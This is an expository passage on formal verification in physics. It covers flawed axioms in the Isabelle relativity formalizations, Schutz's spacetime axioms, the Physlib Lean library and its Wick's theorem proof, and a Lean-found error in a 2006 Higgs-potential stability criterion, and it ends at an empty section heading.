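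More photons and a corrected AxSym would still not be enough, because of one assumption about tangent planes in the file *Theory SpaceTime*. Under this assumption, if e is a location on a cone, another location lies both on the cone and in the tangent plane at e exactly when it is in line with e and the cone's vertex. Unlike two neighbouring assumptions, this one allows e to be the vertex. The code then counts every location as in line with e and the vertex, so every location would have to lie on the cone.

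The entry contains no example that satisfies all the assumptions. Trying to build one would have exposed all three problems, none of which is a fault in Isabelle's kernel.

### General relativity and hypercomputation

The project ultimately concerned computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Stannett and Németi describe a possible way around this, using a spacetime like the one around a slowly rotating black hole. A computer travels along a path on which infinite time passes for it. Its user reaches a particular event in finite time, and the computer can send a signal to that event from every point on its path. The computer runs the program and sends a signal if the program stops. If no signal has arrived when the user reaches the event, the program never stops.

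This claim about *hypercomputation*, or computing what Turing machines cannot, is controversial, so the group wanted a machine to check every step. They planned to formalize general relativity, add a model of computers that move through spacetime, and prove that the halting problem is unsolvable in simple spacetimes but solvable in some others.

The project has reached the first part of that plan. *No Faster-Than-Light Observers (GenRel)* (Stannett, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) extends the speed limit to general relativity, where gravity curves spacetime and observers may accelerate. The new axioms are local. For example, AxEv now applies only to an observer present at the event. Another axiom, AxDiff, states that near any point the conversion between two observers' coordinates is approximately an invertible linear map followed by a shift. The theorem is also local. If observers m and k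 meet, m sees k moving more slowly than light at that moment.

The proof counts the points where lines meet a light cone. Every line through a point inside the cone meets it in one or two points. For any other point, some line through it either misses the cone or meets it in infinitely many points. The map supplied by AxDiff preserves these numbers, so it takes points inside k's light cone to points inside m's. Since k's time axis lies inside k's own cone, k's path must lie inside m's cone, which means k is slower than light.

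The library proves an intermediate inequality that also explains the twin paradox. For two displacements (t, x) and (t′, x′), both slower than light, the square of tt′ − xx′ is at least the product of their squared proper times. The traveller's two legs are (5, 3) and (5, −3), each with a proper time of 4 years, and tt′ − xx′ = 34. The square of the home time is therefore 4² + 4² + 2 · 34 = 100. For any two legs into the future that take the traveller 4 years each, tt′ − xx′ is at least 4 · 4, so the home time is at least 4 + 4 years.

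The Isabelle version of this theorem is also vacuous. Under its light axiom, for any observer at a location p and any straight line in spacetime, the line is tangent at p to some photon's path exactly when the line has speed 1. The code does not require the line to pass through p, so a line of speed 1 that misses p would have to be tangent to a photon's path at p, which is impossible. The axiom can therefore hold only if no observer is ever present anywhere, but the theorem assumes that m is. According to a comment in the code, the axiom differs slightly from the one in the handwritten proof, but the two are equivalent in all relevant contexts. The handwritten version involves only velocities, so it avoids this problem, although it would still need more than the two photons that the code again provides.

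The work was slow. In special relativity, describing lines, planes and cones took about 830 lines of code, while the file with the main proof had about 340. In *Machine Verification of the No-FTL-Observer Theorem for First-Order General Relativity* (2020), Andréka, Higgins and colleagues counted about 6,000 lines for the general theory, with the final proof still unfinished. They also concluded that whoever formalizes a handwritten proof needs an intuitive grasp of the subject to fill its gaps. Stannett completed the proof in January 2023, according to a note in *Theory NoFTLGR*. In 2020 the group still considered the hypercomputation goal achievable, but it had no funding and expected the work to take many years.

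### Schutz's events and paths

The Budapest axioms give every observer a set of coordinates, whereas the system John Schutz published in 1997 has none and follows the style of Hilbert's axioms for geometry. *Towards Formalising Schutz' Axioms for Minkowski Spacetime in Isabelle/HOL* (Schmoetten, Palmer and Fleuriot, 2021) formalizes Schutz's axioms and a series of theorems about the order of events in time.

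The system starts from a set of events, a set of paths and a relation of betweenness. A path is a set of events, and it stands for the history of a particle that moves freely and more slowly than light. The notation [a b c] means that b lies between a and c. The first five axioms of order are:

- O1: if [a b c], then some path contains a, b and c.
- O2: if [a b c], then [c b a].
- O3: if [a b c], then a, b and c are distinct.
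- O4: if [a b c] and [b c d], then [a b d].
- O5: of any three distinct events on a path, one lies between the other two.

Schutz stated O4 only for four distinct events, but Schmoetten and colleagues had to remove that condition. With it, three events could be arranged in a circle, each between the other two, because O4 would not apply without a fourth event. The unrestricted O4 covers the case d = a, so [a b c] and [b c a] give [a b a], which contradicts O3. The stronger O4 also let them weaken O3 to "a and c are distinct", since the rest of O3 follows. A sixth axiom of order is the counterpart of Pasch's axiom in plane geometry, under which a line that enters a triangle through one side must leave through another.

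The simplest axioms of incidence state that there is at least one event, that any two distinct events lie on paths that meet, and that at most one path contains both. The Isabelle formalization also required an axiom that everything on a path is an event, which Schutz had assumed without stating.

Other incidence axioms make this the geometry of relativity. They concern the events on a path Q that no path connects to a given event b outside Q. Suppose Q is the history of an object at rest at x = 0, and b happens at time 0, three light-years away. A particle slower than light needs more than three years to cover that distance, so every event on Q from t = −3 to t = 3 is unreachable from b. In Newton's physics, where speeds have no limit, only the event at t = 0 would be unreachable. In Euclidean geometry, no point would be, because a line connects any two points. Schutz requires at least two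 unreachable events, which rules out both.

This axiom also gives a short proof that every path contains an event. For any event a, either a is on the path or, by the axiom, the path contains at least two events that are unreachable from a.

Two more axioms complete the system. The axiom of symmetry provides maps of spacetime onto itself that leave every event on one path fixed and carry a second path to a third, so that no direction in space is special. The axiom of continuity rules out gaps in a path, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between the rationals. It is about infinite sets of events, so first-order logic cannot express it.

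Schmoetten and colleagues prove theorems about the order of events in time along a path. A chain is a sequence of events in order. They prove that a set of events forms a chain in only one way, apart from reversing it, and that a finite chain divides its path into segments. One of Schutz's proofs relied on an unstated assumption that there is always another event between any two events on a path. They put this assumption in a separate *locale*, Isabelle's term for a named set of assumptions, so that no other theorem could use it by accident. They also reworded an axiom about unreachable events when a proof did not go through. Isabelle's automatic proof search sometimes returned proofs based on highly unexpected facts, and some of these helped them find axioms that needed correction.

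Proofs about order often use the phrase "without loss of generality". For example, two intervals on a path have four endpoints, which can occur in 4! = 24 orders. Swapping the ends of either interval, or swapping the two intervals, changes nothing essential. That leaves 24/8 = 3 cases: the intervals are separate, they overlap, or one contains the other. A textbook proof covers only these three. In a proof assistant, one first proves a general lemma that a claim holds in all 24 orders if it holds in the three cases and the swaps don't affect it. Each later proof must show that the swaps don't affect its own claim, and a careless "without loss of generality" fails at this step.

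### From axioms back to coordinates

Schutz's axioms contain no numbers, so one must construct coordinates from events and paths before deriving that the traveller ages 8 years. Schutz did this on paper. The final results include an isomorphism theorem, which links any system satisfying the axioms to the usual coordinate model. Schutz also proved that the axioms are consistent if the theory of the real numbers is, and that none of them follows from the others.

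Schmoetten and colleagues did not formalize the isomorphism theorem and left proofs about models out of scope. The Budapest group has a related proof on paper that its axioms for general relativity are complete with respect to the standard models, curved spacetimes called Lorentzian manifolds, but the Isabelle entries do not include it. So neither project has a machine-checked theorem that its axioms single out the coordinate model.

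Coordinates are the better starting point for most physics. They make calculation possible, and a model defined from the real numbers cannot contain the kind of contradiction found in the Budapest code. In the Lean forum thread *Special Relativity*, Ettinger (2024) pointed Lean users to the Budapest axioms, but Physlib uses coordinates. Axioms are worth the extra effort for finding out what a result depends on. One example is the speed limit, which a coordinate approach can easily assume in its definition of an observer.

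Proving that the coordinate model satisfies Schutz's axioms would be much easier than proving the full isomorphism theorem, and it would show that the axioms are consistent. Isabelle's locales allow the proof to proceed in stages, starting with the simplest axioms. Each stage makes the theorems already proved from those axioms available for the coordinate model.

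## Physlib, a shared physics library in Lean

Physlib is an open-source physics library in Lean that volunteers write and maintain. They aim to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics, by collecting definitions and theorems in one place and in compatible forms, so that nobody has to formalize them twice. Earlier parts of this report mention Physlib's treatment of units and its coordinate approach to relativity.

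### From HepLean to Physlib

Joseph Tooby-Smith, now at the University of Bath, started the project in 2024 as HepLean, a library for high-energy (particle) physics. Much of this subject consists of calculations rather than theorems. *HepLean* (2024), the paper that introduced the library, treats the result of a calculation as the statement of a theorem and the calculation as its proof.

By May 2025 the project was called PhysLean, and its scope had widened to physics in general. The README in its code repository pointed newcomers to Maxwell's equations, the quantum harmonic oscillator, the tight-binding model of electrons in a crystal, the twin paradox and Wick's theorem. It also listed the two-Higgs-doublet model, where formalization later exposed an error in a published paper.

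In *Maintainer team for PhysLean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) asked on 30 January for volunteers to review contributions and guide the project. Candidates needed a background in physics and some experience of Mathlib's review process, and had to be independent of other affiliations. Tooby-Smith expected the work to take at most an hour a week. The rules came from Mathlib, except that terms last one year instead of two. Four people, including Tooby-Smith, had joined by 3 February.

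In *PhysLean moving again*, Tooby-Smith (2026) announced on 27 February a merger with Lean-QuantumInfo, a library of quantum information theory run by Alex Meiburg. According to *Quantum Information in Lean*, the libraries merged in March 2026, and the combined library, Physlib, moved to the organization that hosts Mathlib. Physlib's README lists seven maintainers: the four from February, plus Meiburg and two co-authors from the quantum information project.

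In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted 207,000 lines of code and 13,915 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in the reviewed parts of Physlib in November 2026. Mathlib had 2.36 million lines and 254,173 declarations. Both declaration counts exclude those that Lean generates automatically. Physlib has about an eleventh as many lines as Mathlib and an eighteenth as many declarations. Its community is also smaller.

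### Starting where a physics paper starts

The README rules out tying the library to any one set of axioms for physics. Contributors can start from the equations that a paper or textbook chapter takes as given and leave the link to a deeper theory for later. The README also requires documentation of the physics for every definition and file, and it restricts the library to mainstream physics.

This leads to a different style from Mathlib's, whose reviewers ask for general results. In Tooby-Smith's thread, contributor Rein Zustand quoted an example of Physlib's philosophy from the Standard Model of particle physics, whose forces correspond to the symmetry group SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1). Some of this group's properties hold for a much larger family of groups, but Physlib's contributors can prove what physicists need for this one group and leave the general versions to whoever wants them. Zustand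 asked for more examples in a written style guide, since contributors could easily disagree about how general a result should be.

### Review and planning

The repository has a reviewed core and a separate area, PhyslibAlpha, for large, AI-generated or imperfect contributions. Reviewers of the core check physical correctness, readability and fit, and they may ask for several rounds of changes. A contribution to PhyslibAlpha must pass automatic style checks and a "one-look" review, in which the reviewer asks whether it is mainstream physics, looks reasonable (readable and without added axioms, for example), and is in the right place. PhyslibAlpha builds on the core and mirrors its layout. If an update breaks code in PhyslibAlpha, the maintainers promise to record the breakage but not to repair it.

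Work on a new area can begin with an API map. In Lean, a concept's API is the set of definitions and basic lemmas through which other files use it. Physlib's home page, *Digitalizing Physics in Lean 4*, describes the maps as wiki-like articles that anyone is welcome to edit or start. Krippendorf and colleagues consider planning more important in physics than in mathematics, because physics papers don't separate their content into definitions and theorems. Deciding what to formalize is often the hardest part of the work.

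HepLean already had a simpler planning tool in 2024, the "informal lemma". It consisted of a statement, a proof hint and a list of the results it would need, all in plain text that Lean did not check. A graph on the project's website showed which of these results people had since formalized.

AI has made reviewers the scarce resource. Krippendorf and colleagues, who include Tooby-Smith, point out that the time an author saves by generating code often becomes extra work for reviewers. Reviewers also used to earn recognition mainly through their own formalizations, which AI has made easy to produce, while reviewing still takes up most of their time. The Mathlib Initiative pays people to review for Mathlib, but Physlib has no comparable organization.

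Krippendorf and colleagues propose citable releases that list every contributor as an author, and they want universities and funders to value library maintenance as much as research papers. As a step toward this, Physlib lets contributors publish signed reports of their work, including reviewing and maintenance. The reports will help only if employers and funders consider them.

### Indices as types

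Two parts of the library show what this work involves. The first concerns index notation, which physicists use to write most of relativity. A displacement in spacetime has components p^μ, where μ stands for time or one of the three directions of space. A tensor can have several such indices, upper or lower. When a letter appears once as an upper and once as a lower index, physicists sum over its values, which is called a contraction. For example, A^μ B_μ means A⁰B₀ + A¹B₁ + A²B₂ + A³B₃.

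The Minkowski metric η lowers an index: p_μ = η_μν p^ν. With time and one space coordinate, lowering changes the sign of the space component, so the first leg of the travelling twin's journey, p^μ = (5, 3), becomes p_μ = (5, −3). Contracting the two gives 25 − 9 = 16, the square of the 4 years on the traveller's clock. Squaring and adding the components of p^μ would instead give 25 + 9 = 34, a value that depends on the observer's motion. If vectors were plain lists of numbers, Lean would accept both sums.

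*Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) prevents the wrong sum by giving every index a "colour". The paper implements complex Lorentz tensors, which have six colours. Two are for the upper and lower indices of ordinary vectors. The other four are for left-handed and right-handed Weyl fermions, two-component objects that physicists use to describe particles like the electron. A tensor's type includes the colours of its indices, so A^μν has the list `[up, up]` and S_μν has `[down, down]`. A function τ maps each colour to its dual, the only colour it can contract with.

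The colours are part of a larger structure called a *tensor species*, which also contains a symmetry group, a vector space for each colour, a contraction map, a metric, and proofs that these satisfy compatibility conditions. One condition is that contraction gives the same number before and after a symmetry transformation, as with the 16 above. Another is that contracting the metric of a colour with the metric of its dual gives the identity, so lowering an index and raising it again restores the original tensor.

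A user can write the product of two tensors with one contraction as

```
{T | μ ν ⊗ T2 | ν σ}ᵀ
```

Lean translates this line into a *tensor tree*, with one node for each operation:

```
contr 1 1 rfl (prod (tensorNode T) (tensorNode T2))
```

The innermost nodes are the two tensors. Their product has four indices, in positions 0 to 3, and `contr` contracts the two labelled ν. The first 1 is the position of the first ν. The second 1 is the position of the second ν among the three indices left after the first ν is removed. This numbering makes it impossible to contract an index with itself. The term `rfl` proves that the two colours are dual, which Lean checks by computing them. Another function turns the whole tree into the tensor it represents.

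A tensor's type records which indices are upper and which are lower, so the notation does not mark them. To lower an index, the user contracts it with the metric, as in `{η' | μ ν ⊗ T | ν σ}ᵀ`. The library uses this method to lower the vector index of the Pauli matrices, which describe the spin of an electron.

Lean reports an error if

- a tensor has the wrong number of indices,
- a contraction joins two colours that are not dual, such as two upper indices,
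- more than two indices in a product have the same letter (unless an inner contraction has already removed a pair), or
- the two sides of a sum or equation have indices of different colours.

The order of the indices may differ between the two sides of an equation. For T^μν = T2^νμ, Lean adds a node that swaps the indices of T2.

Some mistakes still pass the checks. The two indices of the fermion metric ε have the same colour, but swapping them changes its sign, so contracting with the wrong index goes undetected and gives the opposite sign. The program that translates the notation into trees is also unverified, so a bug there could produce a different theorem from the one the user meant to write.

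Tooby-Smith demonstrates the system on a standard exercise, showing that A^μν S_μν = 0 when A is antisymmetric (A^μν = −A^νμ) and S is symmetric (S_μν = S_νμ). These properties give A^μν S_μν = −A^νμ S_νμ. Both indices on the right are summed over, so swapping their names gives −A^μν S_μν. The sum equals its own negative, so it is zero. With two values per index, for example, A has off-diagonal entries a and −a, and S has q in both of those places, so the sum is aq − aq = 0.

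On paper this takes one line, but the Lean proof needs twelve rewriting steps and a final check. Two steps substitute the hypotheses about A and S, which introduces two index swaps. The next steps move the swaps out of the product and past both contractions, which formally corresponds to renaming the letters. The remaining steps bring the minus sign to the front. The tree allows such steps because replacing any branch with another that represents the same tensor doesn't change the value of the whole tree. Krippendorf and colleagues list index contraction among the recurring physics tasks that could use dedicated tactics.

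### Wick's theorem

In quantum field theory, operators called fields create and annihilate particles, and predictions depend on averages of long products of them. Wick's theorem reduces such a product to pairs. This leads to Feynman diagrams, the pictures particle physicists use to organize their calculations. *Digitalizing Wick's theorem* (Tooby-Smith, 2025) describes a Lean proof with 193 definitions and 929 lemmas in 52 files. Tooby-Smith believes it is the first formalization of the theorem in any proof assistant.

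Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be bosonic fields, the kind that describes photons, each at some point in spacetime. Every field is a sum φᵢ = cᵢ + aᵢ of a part that creates a particle and a part that annihilates one. The order of operators matters, and the commutator [a, b] = ab − ba measures by how much. The theorem relates two ways of reordering a product:

- Time ordering, T, puts fields at later times to the left of fields at earlier times.
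- Normal ordering, N, puts creation parts to the left of annihilation parts.

Normal ordering is useful because an annihilation part gives zero when it acts on the vacuum, the state without particles. The vacuum average of any normal-ordered product of fields is therefore zero. The contraction of two fields, which has nothing to do with the contraction of indices, is the difference between the two orderings:

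Dᵢⱼ = T(φᵢφⱼ) − N(φᵢφⱼ)

If φ₁ is later than φ₂, then T(φ₁φ₂) is φ₁φ₂, which expands to c₁c₂ + c₁a₂ + a₁c₂ + a₁a₂. Only a₁c₂ is out of normal order, and N replaces it with c₂a₁. So D₁₂ = a₁c₂ − c₂a₁ = [a₁, c₂]. For the fields the theorem covers, this commutator behaves like an ordinary number, so it can be moved anywhere in a product.

Wick's theorem states that a time-ordered product equals a sum over every way of pairing up some, all or none of the fields. Each term is the product of the contractions of the pairs, times the normal-ordered product of the fields left over. For four bosonic fields there are ten terms:

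```
T(φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄) = N(φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄)
  + D₁₂ N(φ₃φ₄) + D₁₃ N(φ₂φ₄) + D₁₄ N(φ₂φ₃)
  + D₂₃ N(φ₁φ₄) + D₂₄ N(φ₁φ₃) + D₃₄ N(φ₁φ₂)
  + D₁₂D₃₄ + D₁₃D₂₄ + D₁₄D₂₃
```

Only the last three terms contribute to the vacuum average. Each corresponds to one way of joining four points with two lines in a Feynman diagram. Isserlis' theorem, the counterpart in probability theory, expresses the average of a product of normally distributed variables in terms of the averages of pairs. For a single variable x with mean 0 and variance 1, every pair contributes a factor of 1, so the three pairings give an average of 3 for x⁴.

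Swapping two fermionic fields, which describe particles such as electrons, changes the sign of the product. Putting the partners in D₁₃D₂₄ next to each other requires moving φ₃ past φ₂, so this term becomes negative.

#### The algebra behind the Lean proof

Tooby-Smith does not prove the theorem for the operators of a particular quantum field theory. The Lean version starts with all sums and products of creation and annihilation parts, at first with no rules for exchanging them. It then imposes four:

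1. Two creation parts commute.
2. Two annihilation parts commute.
3. A bosonic part commutes with a fermionic one.
4. The commutator of any two parts commutes with every part.

For two fermionic parts, the anticommutator ab + ba replaces the commutator throughout. The resulting algebra, `WickAlgebra`, contains only what the proof needs, and the fourth rule lets contractions move freely. Wick's theorem then holds for any operators that satisfy the four rules. Following Physlib's usual method, the proof starts from the rules, and whoever constructs a field theory can later prove that its operators obey them.

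Lean represents a choice of pairs by the positions of the fields, numbered from zero, so the term D₁₃D₂₄ corresponds to {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}. The type of such choices, `WickContraction`, depends only on the number of fields, so Lean can compute all ten choices for a product of four fields.

#### The induction

The proof is by induction on the number of fields. With no fields, both sides equal 1. The step from three fields to four shows how the argument works.

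1. Take the latest field out of the time-ordered product. If this is φ₁, then T(φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄) = φ₁ T(φ₂φ₃φ₄).
2. Apply the theorem for three fields, which gives T(φ₂φ₃φ₄) = N(φ₂φ₃φ₄) + D₂₃φ₄ + D₂₄φ₃ + D₃₄φ₂.
3. Multiply each term by φ₁ and restore normal order. The creation part c₁ is already in its place on the left. The annihilation part a₁ has to move to the right, and it leaves a commutator behind for every field it passes. Since φ₁ is the latest field, these commutators are the contractions D₁₂, D₁₃ and D₁₄. The first term becomes N(φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄) + D₁₂N(φ₃φ₄) + D₁₃N(φ₂φ₄) + D₁₄N(φ₂φ₃). The second becomes D₂₃N(φ₁φ₄) + D₂₃D₁₄, and the other two follow the same pattern.
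4. Check that the sum is complete. In any pairing of the four fields, φ₁ is either alone or paired with a field that the other two have left free. Each pairing therefore comes from exactly one pairing of φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄. The count is 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10.

In Lean, the fourth step is a separate lemma, `insertLift_sum`, about sums over pairings in general. If the latest field is not the first, or if some fields are fermionic, every step also has to keep track of signs. Tooby-Smith reports that handling the signs takes up a considerable part of the proof.

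The library also contains two variants. One expands a product without time ordering. The other expands the time ordering of a normal-ordered product, and its sum leaves out every pairing that joins two fields at the same time. Its proof combines the first two versions with another induction on the number of fields.

### One library or many

*Algebraic Completeness of Feynman Premeasures* (2026) proves a Wick theorem in Lean by a different method. The proof differentiates the exponential of a quadratic expression in a variable j once for each field, then sets j to zero. The product rule generates the pairings. The result concerns averages, whereas Tooby-Smith's is an identity between operators, so using one development in the other would require a further theorem.

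Meiburg worries about this kind of scattering. In the discussion that Tooby-Smith opened about the merger, Meiburg described a string of standalone physics projects that duplicated work and had poor or incompatible definitions, and whose developers had no interest in contributing to a common library. Zustand objected that the Python libraries SciPy and scikit-learn do well as separate packages, with scikit-learn using SciPy. Meiburg replied that Mathlib has succeeded because it is tightly integrated, and that the two physics libraries should share their treatment of Hilbert spaces, the spaces of quantum states.

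Other projects already use the library. In *Physics as Code*, Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith (2026) put their work on SU(5) models, which unify three of the forces of nature, in Physlib instead of a separate repository. Later contributors can extend their description of a model's charges without rebuilding it. *PhysProver* (2026) uses PhysLean's theorems to train an AI system that proves theorems in physics.

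Asher and Pellegrino's figures give a rough idea of how much each library's code builds on itself. An inline claim is a fact proved inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can use it. "Text used once" is the share of the code in declarations that are used exactly once elsewhere in the library. A private declaration is one that no other file can use.

| Library | Lines of code | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Private declarations |
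|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.36 million | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| Physlib | 207,000 | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| Tau Ceti (AI-generated mathematics) | 6.5 million | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| Atlas (AI-generated) | 1.8 million | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

Physlib keeps almost all its results open to other files, as Mathlib does. But its share of text used once is about the same as Tau Ceti's, so it does not yet have much of the reuse that justifies a shared library, though Physlib is young and the count ignores uses by outside projects. The merger has also produced little common code so far, since Physlib's README still describes the general and quantum halves as "essentially disjoint".

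Projects outside Physlib can produce code much faster. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI project on a theorem about quantum entanglement and computation. It produced 126,367 lines of Lean in 110 days, from March to June 2026, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. Physlib's two halves took more than two years to reach 207,000 lines. In *sloplib* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, asks what exactly would be wrong with letting AI write a library badly. He needed many facts about elliptic curves and thought AI could supply them, with proofs perhaps ten times as long as they should be.

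Buzzard's question has no strong answer for proofs. Once the kernel has accepted a clumsy proof, nobody has to read it, and a better one can replace it without affecting any other theorem. A poor definition does more damage because every theorem that uses it may need restating. Reviewers' time is therefore best spent on definitions and statements, and fast projects can build on the approved ones. PhyslibAlpha allows this within one repository, but moving its results into the core still depends on the same few reviewers.

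## An error found in a paper on the Higgs potential

One of the first research papers anyone tried to formalize for Physlib turned out to have a false main theorem. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel et al., 2006) gave a test for whether a theory with two Higgs fields has a lowest-energy state, and physicists have used it as a standard reference ever since. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes adding the 2006 results to Physlib as a "tick-box exercise". Because the 2006 paper was written in a mathematical style, the job looked easy and mistakes seemed unlikely, and nothing in the literature suggested that the theorem was wrong.

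### Why the potential needs a lower bound

The Higgs field fills all of space and gives other elementary particles their masses. Its value at each point is a doublet, a pair of complex numbers. The Standard Model has one such field, and the two-Higgs-doublet model adds another. Coyle, Ireland and Wagner write that this model is of interest because many well-motivated extensions of the Standard Model reduce to it at low energies.

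The potential V is the energy density of the fields when they have the same values everywhere. In the vacuum, the fields take values that make V as small as possible. If V has no lower limit, there is no vacuum, because the fields could always release more energy by moving to values where V is lower. Physicists therefore require V to be bounded below, meaning that some number c satisfies c ≤ V for all values of the fields. They call a potential with this property stable.

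With a single doublet Φ, the test is easy. Let x = ‖Φ‖², the sum of the squared sizes of its two components. The potential is

V = m²x + λx²

where m² is the name of a parameter that can be negative. If λ is positive, the second term dominates at large x, and V has a minimum. For example, −2x + x² is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −1. If λ is negative, V falls without limit. If λ is zero, only m²x remains, which is bounded below exactly when m² ≥ 0.

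### From two doublets to one vector

The most general potential for two doublets has 14 real parameters, and the doublets themselves have four complex components, or eight real numbers. Fortunately, V depends only on four combinations of these:

- K₀ = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖²
- K₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂)
- K₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂)
- K₃ = ‖Φ₁‖² − ‖Φ₂‖²

Here Φ₁†Φ₂ is the complex inner product of the doublets. The four numbers always satisfy K₀ ≥ 0 and K₁² + K₂² + K₃² ≤ K₀², the same condition that puts a point of spacetime on or inside the future light cone. Conversely, any four real numbers that satisfy this condition come from some pair of doublets. Two pairs of doublets with the same K differ only by a symmetry of the Standard Model, which leaves V unchanged.

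If K₀ = 0, both fields are zero and so is V. Otherwise, let k be the vector (K₁, K₂, K₃) divided by K₀. Its length is at most 1. Multiplying both doublets by the same number changes K₀ but not k, so K₀ measures the overall size of the fields and k can be thought of as their direction. The potential becomes

V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k)

where J₂ comes from the quadratic terms of the potential and J₄ from the quartic ones. For any fixed k, this has the same form as the potential of a single doublet, with K₀ in place of x. Tooby-Smith formalized the whole reduction in Lean and found it correct.

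### The 2006 condition and a counterexample

The mistake is in the next step. Maniatis and colleagues state that the potential is at least marginally stable if and only if, for every k of length at most 1,

J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

This is the single-doublet test applied to each direction separately. Their Theorem 1 reduces it to evaluating a few functions at no more than ten points.

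The condition is necessary. If it fails at some k, V falls without limit as K₀ grows in that direction. But it is not sufficient, as Tooby-Smith shows with the potential for which

J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)².

J₄ is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ is then zero, and so is J₂. The condition therefore holds.

Now take a direction close to that one, with k₁ = 1 − ε, k₃ = 0 and k₂ negative, and let k have length exactly 1. Then k₂ = −√(ε(2 − ε)), and

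V = −√(ε(2 − ε))·K₀ + ε²K₀².

A quadratic −bx + ax² with a and b positive has minimum value −b²/(4a), so the lowest value of V in this direction is −(2 − ε)/(4ε).

| ε | K₀ at the minimum | Lowest V in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.8 | −4.75 |
| 0.01 | 705 | −49.75 |
| 0.001 | 22,355 | −499.75 |

The minimum falls without limit as ε shrinks, so V has no lower bound, although V is zero for every K₀ when ε = 0.

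The same potential can be written directly in terms of the doublets as

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

which allows an even shorter check. Let Φ₁ = (a, 0) and Φ₂ = (a − i, 0) for a real number a. The difference between them has length 1, so the quartic term is 1. The inner product is a² − ia, so the quadratic term is −2a. This gives V = 1 − 2a, which is −199 at a = 100 and has no lower limit. Tooby-Smith, whose Lean proof uses a different family of doublets, expects that many readers would naively think this potential stable. Its quartic term is never negative, and wherever that term is zero, the quadratic term is zero as well.

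### One bound for every direction

Maniatis and colleagues justify their condition by saying that it is equivalent to V ≥ 0 for K₀ → ∞ "in all possible directions". That equivalence is correct, and it implies that V has a lower bound in each direction, but stability requires a single bound that works for all directions. The order of "for every" and "there is" matters here, just as the fact that for every whole number there is a larger one doesn't imply that there is a number larger than all of them.

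In Physlib, the definition of stability makes the order explicit:

`∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H`

In words, there is a real number c such that the potential with parameters P is at least c for every pair of doublets H. Anyone proving this has to supply c before knowing H. The 2006 argument gives a bound only after the direction is known, so it cannot be turned into a Lean proof.

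Tooby-Smith's reading of "marginally stable" is the natural one, because the paper says that a stable potential must have a lower bound. A defender of the paper could instead read the term as only a name for the condition. Theorem 1 would then still hold as a classification, but it would no longer establish whether a marginally stable potential has a lower bound.

### The corrected criterion

The potential is bounded below if and only if there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k of length at most 1,

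- J₄(k) ≥ 0, and
- if J₂(k) < 0, then J₂(k)² ≤ 4c·J₄(k).

The proof treats each k separately but uses the same c for every k. If J₄ and J₂ are both at least zero, V is never negative. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the minimum of V is −J₂²/(4J₄), which is at least −c exactly when the inequality holds. The inequality also excludes any k where J₂ is negative and J₄ is zero. In the counterexample, c would have to be at least (2 − ε)/(4ε) for every small ε, which is impossible.

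A small change to the counterexample gives a stable potential. The new potential has the same J₂ = k₂, but J₄ = 1 − k₁, without the square. J₄ is still zero only where k₁ = 1, so the 2006 condition holds as before. Since k₂² ≤ 1 − k₁² ≤ 2(1 − k₁), c = ½ now satisfies the criterion and V never falls below −½. Both potentials have J₂ = J₄ = 0 in the critical direction. They differ in how quickly J₄ approaches zero near that direction, and the 2006 condition does not depend on this.

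The corrected criterion is harder to use because it still requires finding c. Tooby-Smith believes it is an open question whether anyone can simplify it further, and invites readers to try. Some condition on the 14 parameters alone must determine stability, because Alfred Tarski proved that any statement built from polynomial inequalities, "for every real number" and "there is a real number" is equivalent to one without those phrases. But the general methods for finding these conditions can produce enormous formulas, so the practical question is whether there is such a condition that physicists could use.

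### What the error changes

Maniatis and colleagues distinguish three grades of stability. A potential is stable in the strong sense if J₄ is positive for every k. It is stable in the weak sense if J₄ is never negative and J₂ is positive wherever J₄ is zero. Marginal stability also allows J₂ to be zero there.

The error affects only potentials that are marginal but neither strongly nor weakly stable. Weak stability guarantees a lower bound on V. If J₂ is positive in every direction where J₄ is zero, it is also positive in nearby directions, so V cannot be negative there. In the remaining directions, J₄ stays above some fixed positive number, so a single lower bound on V holds for all of them.

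Marginal potentials lie on a boundary. Adding δK₀ to the counterexample, for any positive δ, makes it weakly stable and therefore bounded below, while subtracting δK₀ makes it unstable in a way that the 2006 condition detects. A physicist testing randomly chosen parameters would almost never land on this boundary.

Symmetry can still force J₄ to be zero in some directions, as it does in the minimal supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model, one of the paper's examples. For that model, the paper requires J₂ to be strictly positive in those directions, so its result is a case of weak stability and remains correct. The potential stays bounded below even when J₂ is zero in one of them, because J₂ can then be negative by at most a fixed multiple of |k₃|, while J₄ is at least a fixed positive multiple of k₃², so a single c satisfies the corrected criterion.

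Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because many other authors consider only the quartic term when they discuss stability, and the error does not affect their conclusions. Krippendorf and colleagues, who include Tooby-Smith, also describe the problem modestly, as missed edge cases that make the condition insufficient in a marginal case. The *European Physical Journal C*, which had published the original paper, received a *Correction* (2026) on 16 April, five weeks after the date on Tooby-Smith's paper. The journal published it on 6 July.

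### How common are such errors?

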